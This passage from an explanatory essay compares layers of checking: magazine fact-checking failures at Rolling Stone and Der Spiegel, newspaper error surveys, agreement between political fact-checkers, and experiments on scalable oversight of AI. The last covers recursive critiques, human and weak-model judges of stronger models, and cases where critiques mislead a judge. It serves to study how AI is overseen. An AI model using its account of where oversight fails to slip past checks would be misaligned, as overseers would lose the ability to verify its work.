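Erdely uncovered the problem herself. A week after publication, she asked Jackie again for the name of the man who had supposedly organised the attack. Jackie gave one but was unsure how to spell it, and Erdely could not connect him to the fraternity or to the pool where Jackie said he worked. By then a *Washington Post* reporter was preparing a story that cast serious doubt on Erdely's. After another call with Jackie, Erdely told Woods that she had lost confidence in the account.

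The editors thought they had been too accommodating to someone they believed was a rape survivor, and saw no need to change their procedures. Columbia Journalism Review disagrees, because Jackie had never asked the editors not to contact the friends. The investigators recommend a clear policy of checking unflattering claims with the people concerned. This policy would have especially helped the checker, who would not have had to win an argument with a senior editor.

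### Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel

The German weekly *Der Spiegel* has far more checkers than *Rolling Stone*. Its documentation department employs about 80 people, roughly 50 of whom verify articles. Department heads, chief editors and copy editors also read them before publication, according to Stol.it's *Der Spiegel macht eigenen Betrugsfall zur Titelgeschichte*. Claas Relotius still published invented scenes and characters there for years. He wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for the magazine and its website, not all of them faked, and won around 40 journalism prizes.

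A three-person commission investigated the fraud and published its findings in Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). The report is harsh about the magazine, even though two of the commission's members worked there and one of them had briefly helped look into the accusations before Relotius confessed.

Relotius wrote reportage, long narrative articles built around scenes that the reporter has witnessed. The magazine's rules called for less verification of such scenes than of ordinary news, and he exploited this. He drew checkers' attention to minor points and told them not to bother with others, saying he had the information from police on the spot. His editors admired the writing. One of them, Ullrich Fichtner, later said that an editor is pleased to receive such a text and does not start by looking for reasons to doubt it.

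The checking was weak even by the magazine's own rules. Specialists in the subject checked most articles, but since 2001 Relotius's department had relied on its own checker for stories from anywhere in the world. This checker rarely consulted the specialists, and colleagues noticed how few corrections he made. When they rechecked Relotius's articles after the scandal, they found many ordinary factual errors the checker had missed. The department's managers concluded that very careful checking could have exposed the fraud, but only if someone had already been sceptical.

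People outside the chain had also noticed problems in Relotius's work. In 2014 a reader found inconsistencies in an article he had written for the Swiss magazine *NZZ Folio*, which printed a correction and stopped working with him. *Der Spiegel* never looked into this before hiring him. In November 2015 a reader who had used simple Google searches emailed *Der Spiegel* a detailed list of errors in another of his articles, addressed to the editor-in-chief and to Matthias Geyer, the head of Relotius's department. Nobody replied or asked the checkers to investigate, and Geyer says he doesn't remember the email.

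In 2017 the magazine's television team went to Iraq and found one of two boys whom Relotius had described as brothers sent on suicide attacks. The boys were apparently not brothers, and several other details were wrong. A senior member of the team is sure that he mentioned this to one of the department's heads, all of whom deny knowing about it. Relotius then came to the editing room and explained away the discrepancies. The team dropped the matter, partly because they assumed that the checkers had verified his article. Dana at *Rolling Stone* had also relied on a check that had not settled the question.

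Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, finally exposed Relotius. In November 2018 the two were writing a story about migrants heading for the United States and an American militia waiting for them at the border. Moreno found that a militiaman called "Jaeger" in Relotius's half had appeared in *The New York Times* under another name. He emailed the checker in confidence, and the checker replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

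On 16 November, Moreno told Geyer that Relotius's half was false. Geyer said he had no reason to doubt Relotius and, by his own account, warned Moreno that he was destroying either a colleague or himself. Two days later Moreno sent written evidence, including the Instagram profile of the real "Jaeger", but nobody at the magazine contacted the man. Geyer forwarded the email to Relotius and asked for a response, which Moreno did not see for three weeks. Meanwhile, *Der Spiegel* published a cover story on climate change with scenes by Relotius from a Pacific island he had never visited.

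Moreno went to Arizona and filmed two militiamen who said they had never met Relotius. Relotius answered with an email from one man's wife, which he had altered to suggest that he had spoken to her husband. Fichtner, who was about to become one of the magazine's chief editors, thought the email was strong evidence and questioned the videos. To show how easily such evidence could be faked, Moreno had a friend send the magazine an absurd message from an address almost identical to another supposed militiaman's. He also suggested searching Relotius's mailbox for the original email. Staff found it there on 13 December, and Relotius confessed that day.

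Fichtner said that Moreno had presented his case badly and that he himself had felt like a judge with only circumstantial evidence. Geyer pointed out that the accusation concerned just one article at first. It was reasonable not to conclude that Relotius was guilty on one colleague's word, but Fichtner and Geyer could have learned a great deal from a few phone calls. They could also have left his scenes out of the cover story without deciding whether he was guilty. The commission thought Moreno's email of 18 November was clear enough to act on.

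Moreno had never met Relotius and had spoken to him on the phone only once. According to Schuler's *Telling it like it is*, Moreno believes this helped him see through the fraud. Relotius's editors and checkers knew him as a modest, likeable colleague who often asked for advice.

The commission proposed choosing a page at random each week and checking the article on it much more thoroughly. Checkers would ask the writer for notes, photographs and contact details for the people in the story. If an issue had 50 articles, all equally likely to be picked, a reporter who published 60 articles over the years would have about a 70% chance of being checked this way at least once. Picking pages instead of articles would make long stories like Relotius's more likely to be checked. The random checks also wouldn't depend on staff accusing colleagues, which many told the commission they were reluctant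 to do.

### Errors that reach print and errors that don't

Scandals show how a chain of checkers can fail, but not how often it does. The main evidence on ordinary errors comes from surveys by the journalism researcher Scott Maier, who asked people mentioned or otherwise directly involved in American newspaper stories whether the stories were accurate. Slate reports that about 69% of the 3,600 people surveyed in one study responded. They found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they reviewed.

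The newspapers had corrected only 23 of those 1,220 stories. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) gives some of Maier's possible explanations. People may not have known how to report an error, and reporters and editors may have ignored reports to avoid embarrassment. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories, so a newspaper that publishes many corrections may simply be more willing to admit its mistakes.

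Error rates are similar elsewhere. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl report that news sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss newspaper stories and 52% of Italian ones, compared with 48% in the US. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl report that the American figure is 61% when it includes subjective errors, and say that error rates have been increasing for decades. Stray reproduces a table from Maier's 2005 paper that shows a rise from 47% in 1980 to 55% in 1999 and 61% in 2005. But the two earlier studies covered fewer than 300 stories each, and differences between the newspapers could account for some of the increase.

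All these figures depend on the sources being right. Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2006) warns that the figures may be somewhat exaggerated because sources are too closely involved to judge perfectly. The surveys can also miss errors, since a source may know only part of a story and usually won't report a mistake that they gave the reporter. Jackie, for example, might well have approved most of what *Rolling Stone* printed about her.

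The surveys also count only the errors that got past the reporter, the editors and the copy desk. If half of a newspaper's stories contain an error, its editors may have caught very little, or they may have removed ten times as many errors from the drafts. Magazines could count the corrections on their marked-up drafts, but they rarely publish such counts.

No published study seems to compare the accuracy of similar articles with and without a fact-check. Comparing magazines with newspapers wouldn't be enough, because magazine writers often have weeks on a story and may make fewer mistakes to begin with. The lack of evidence has practical consequences. One editor told Borel and colleagues that everyone on the staff thought a full-time checker would greatly improve quality, but the company wanted a clearer sign that it would make money.

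The *Spiegel* commission also proposed publishing one randomly chosen article each week without any check by the documentation department, which could have helped to fill this gap. Some people at the magazine suspected that checking made writers careless, and the aim was to make them behave as if nobody would catch their mistakes. If the magazine also had outsiders look for errors in the unchecked articles and in a random sample of checked ones, it could measure what checking adds. The sample would include only about 50 unchecked articles a year. Writers who knew that any article could go unchecked might also take more care over all of them, so the result would apply only to a newsroom with such a lottery.

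### When two organisations check the same claim

Organisations that check politicians' statements publish their verdicts, so researchers can at least see whether they agree. Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Both had checked only about one in ten of the statements. On those, their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between, which PolitiFact rates "half true" or "mostly false".

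*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), by Lee, Xiong and colleagues in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, reached a much more favourable result for PolitiFact and Snopes, a site known for investigating rumours. In 22,349 articles, the researchers found 749 claims that both organisations had checked. After allowing for minor differences in ratings, they found only one contradiction.

Lim counted disagreements between neighbouring ratings that Lee and colleagues largely set aside. The mix of claims also affects agreement rates. If two organisations each picked 95% of claims at random to rate false, they would still agree about 90% of the time, so high agreement on a collection of hoaxes is less impressive than it looks. Lim's scale corrects for this chance agreement.

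Mixed claims are harder to rate for much the same reason that atypia is harder for pathologists to diagnose than invasive cancer. Suppose a politician says that crime has doubled, when it has doubled in one city but fallen nationally. Two checkers may both have the figures right and still rate the claim differently, because they disagree about what the politician meant, how much the missing context matters and where "half true" ends.

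Agreement between two fact-checking organisations doesn't show that they are right, since both may have relied on the same faulty statistics or mistaken expert. To measure their accuracy, researchers would need claims whose truth became clear only after both had published their verdicts.

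## Critiques of critiques: a controlled test of added layers

Exam questions have official answers, so researchers can score every layer of judgment exactly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, used them to test whether people find it easier to judge a critique than to write one. This matters because AI systems increasingly do work that people can't check directly, such as long mathematical proofs. People might still be able to supervise these systems by judging criticisms of their work. If a critic says that step 40 of a proof is wrong, the next reader can start there.

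### Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques

The researchers recruited 32 Chinese graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. They used 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects: English reading, Chinese reading, school mathematics, visual puzzles and the reasoning part of the civil service exam.

At the first level, people answered a question and explained their reasoning. At the second, someone read two of these answers and wrote a critique that ended with their own choice of answer. At the third, called a critique of critiques, someone read the two answers and two critiques of them, and again chose an answer. The same 32 people worked at every level, with random assignments and a limit of 20 minutes per question.

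One Chinese reading question asked which of four options did not reflect the value of traditional crafts. One person chose the option about farm tools, and another chose the option about medical pottery because the passage mentioned pottery only as a household item. Two critics agreed with the second person and pointed to the same mismatch, which anyone judging their critiques could check against a single phrase in the passage.

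Accuracy rose at each step in every subject:

| Subject | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

People also became more confident at each step, except on the civil service questions, where confidence levelled off. They mostly got a little faster. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 for a critique of critiques. In mathematics it rose slightly, from 14.6 to 15.5 minutes, so judging two critiques took about as long as solving the problem.

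That may be because people were still solving the problem. In a pure meta-review, they would only judge which critique was better, but here everyone had to choose an answer and could reject both critiques. People seem inclined to redo the original task even when given a different one. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the system's.

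### Spending the same effort on a vote

A critique of critiques requires two answers, two critiques and a final judgment, which are five separate pieces of work and may involve five people. In mathematics these took about 74 minutes in total, compared with 15 for a single answer. The difference between 90.6% and 66.3% therefore doesn't show that the layers helped, because five people might do better than one however they divide the work.

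Wen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the critique of critiques with majority votes that took about the same effort. One vote used five independent answers. The other used three critiques of the same two answers, which also makes five pieces of work.

| Subject | Vote among five answers | Vote among three critiques | One critique of critiques | Gain over the vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
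| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% | 0.2 points |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 4.0 points |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 |
| Visual puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 2.6 points |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% | 1.0 point |

Averaged over the five subjects, accuracy was 16 points higher with a critique of critiques than with a single answer. A vote among five answers would have produced 11.5 of those points. Having three people write critiques instead of answers added 2.9 points, and replacing the third critique with a critique of critiques added the remaining 1.6.

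The vote among critiques was also less accurate than it could have been. If the three critics had erred independently on the civil service questions, their majority would have been right at least 93% of the time, but it was right 85% of the time, barely better than one critic. Some questions were probably hard for everyone, and all three critics had read the same two answers, so a persuasive wrong answer could have misled them all. A person who reads the critics' reasons, rather than just counting their votes, might notice this.

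Wen and colleagues have some evidence that the final judges did more than count. They also tallied the two answers and two critiques each judge had read, breaking ties at random, and the judges beat this tally by about six points on average. But the tally is easier to beat than the vote among critiques, because it includes one fewer person's work and gives the answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques.

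### What a test of 64 questions can show

One question out of 64 accounts for 1.6 percentage points. The critique of critiques beat the vote among critiques by about five questions out of 320, and more than half of that lead came from mathematics.

Suppose the two methods had different results on 25 of the 320 questions, with the critique of critiques right on 15 and the vote right on 10. Two equally accurate methods would produce a gap at least this large about 42% of the time. These results would also fit a true advantage of four percentage points for the extra layer or a true disadvantage of one point. With disagreements this common, a test would need roughly 2,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 1.6 points.

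The extra layer did at least as well as the vote in every subject, which is mildly encouraging. In English and mathematics, Wen and colleagues also added another level, in which someone judged two critiques of critiques, and accuracy rose to 67.2% and 93.8%, respectively. The best votes with the same total effort, now seven pieces of work, reached 63.3% and 91.1%. The same problem applies to the extra level's lead, which amounts to about four questions out of 128.

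The experiment gives good evidence that people can use each other's reasoning to improve on a single answer, but much weaker evidence that a fifth person should critique the critiques rather than write another critique. Even a clear advantage for critiques of critiques might not carry over to harder work. These questions had a handful of possible answers and took about a quarter of an hour, so the last person could check the critics by solving the problem again. Someone checking a long proof written by an AI system might not be able to do that.

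### People judging AI critiques

To get closer to that situation, the researchers chose harder mathematics questions and an exam for English majors, on which AI did better than the participants. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, one about ten times larger than the other, wrote the answers, critiques and critiques of critiques. A person then made the final judgment at each level.

| Task and model | Person alone | AI alone | Person judging AI answers | Person judging AI critiques | Person judging AI critiques of critiques |
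|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Average | 39.1% | 56.8% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

In the first three rows, people did better with AI critiques than with AI answers alone, then worse with critiques of those critiques. In the fourth row, the pattern reversed. The differences are again only a few questions each, and on average the critiques of critiques made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from letting people compare two AI answers.

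It is still notable that people improved on AI systems that outperformed them. When people judged AI critiques, they were right 64.5% of the time, while the critiques themselves were right 59% of the time. This part of the study has no voting comparison, though, so it can't show whether several people comparing the AI answers would have done as well. (Voting among repeated answers from one model might not help much, since Li and Hai found that such answers tend to share the same errors.)

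One possible explanation is that people answered the questions they understood and trusted the AI on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that this helps to explain the result of an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. They reanalysed the experiment's factual questions and found that participants did best on those where they asked the model nothing. Participants tended to be wrong more often when their conversations were longer, perhaps because they talked longest about questions they found difficult. If people succeed mainly by supplying knowledge that the AI lacks, their contribution will shrink as AI systems improve, however many layers of critique they read.

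In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who discussed the questions with it were right significantly less often, at 69%. As a second layer, these people fell short of the break-even ratio, which is three here.

Other participants first read the model's arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own result. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques, but finding more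 flaws doesn't by itself show a gain in accuracy.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time and could research the model's answers online. Half of them also got questions from the model to guide their research. The questions didn't help overall, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The rising confidence that Wen and colleagues recorded is therefore weak evidence that judging had become easier. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to these simple methods. They compared people with a policy of always trusting the model, which is a useful baseline but not the same as comparing them with a vote that takes the same amount of work.

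Nobody seems to have repeated the human experiment on critiques of critiques with enough questions to show whether the extra layer is more accurate than a vote. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for scientific papers, in which four recruited reviewers examined an AI system's critique of a manuscript while the system examined four human reviews. This feasibility study was far too small to measure accuracy.

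### AI judging AI

Wen and colleagues tested several AI models on questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge, with models filling every role. They concluded that the models had "notable limitations" at the higher levels of criticism. They recommend training models to find the decisive errors in an argument instead of just combining earlier judgments.

A revised version of the paper adds an experiment in which one model answered mathematics problems and criticised its own work, and a second model made the final judgment. The researchers used these judgments to train a scoring system, then tested how well it picked correct answers. The second model generally did better with higher-level critiques when it was the weaker of the two, but did better judging the answers directly when it was the stronger. Wen and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's critiques can mislead a stronger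 judge.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives clearer evidence from newer models of when a critique helps. A stronger model answered programming and logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether each answer was correct. In one condition, the judge read only the stronger model's defence of its answer. In another, it also read a review by a second copy of the stronger model, which could agree or disagree with the answer. Adding this review raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made almost no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

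The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested its objections. In one programming problem, a judge without a critic had approved a faulty program after trying the sample inputs. When the critic supplied an input on which the program failed, the judge worked through it and changed its verdict.

In one of the pairs where the critic made little difference, the judge checked the program less when a critic was present. Among its correct verdicts, the share that involved real checking fell from 67% when it saw only the answer to 16% when it also saw the critic's opening statement. The judge was not always deferring to the critic when it failed to check. In one case, the critic correctly said that a program failed on an input of zero, but the judge rejected the objection by citing a safeguard the program did not contain.

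Further rounds of argument added nothing in the three pairs where the critic helped. The judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the whole debate or only the critic's first statement. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest that a single independent critique may often be enough. They did not compare it with a vote among several judges, which might have been an equally good use of the extra computation.
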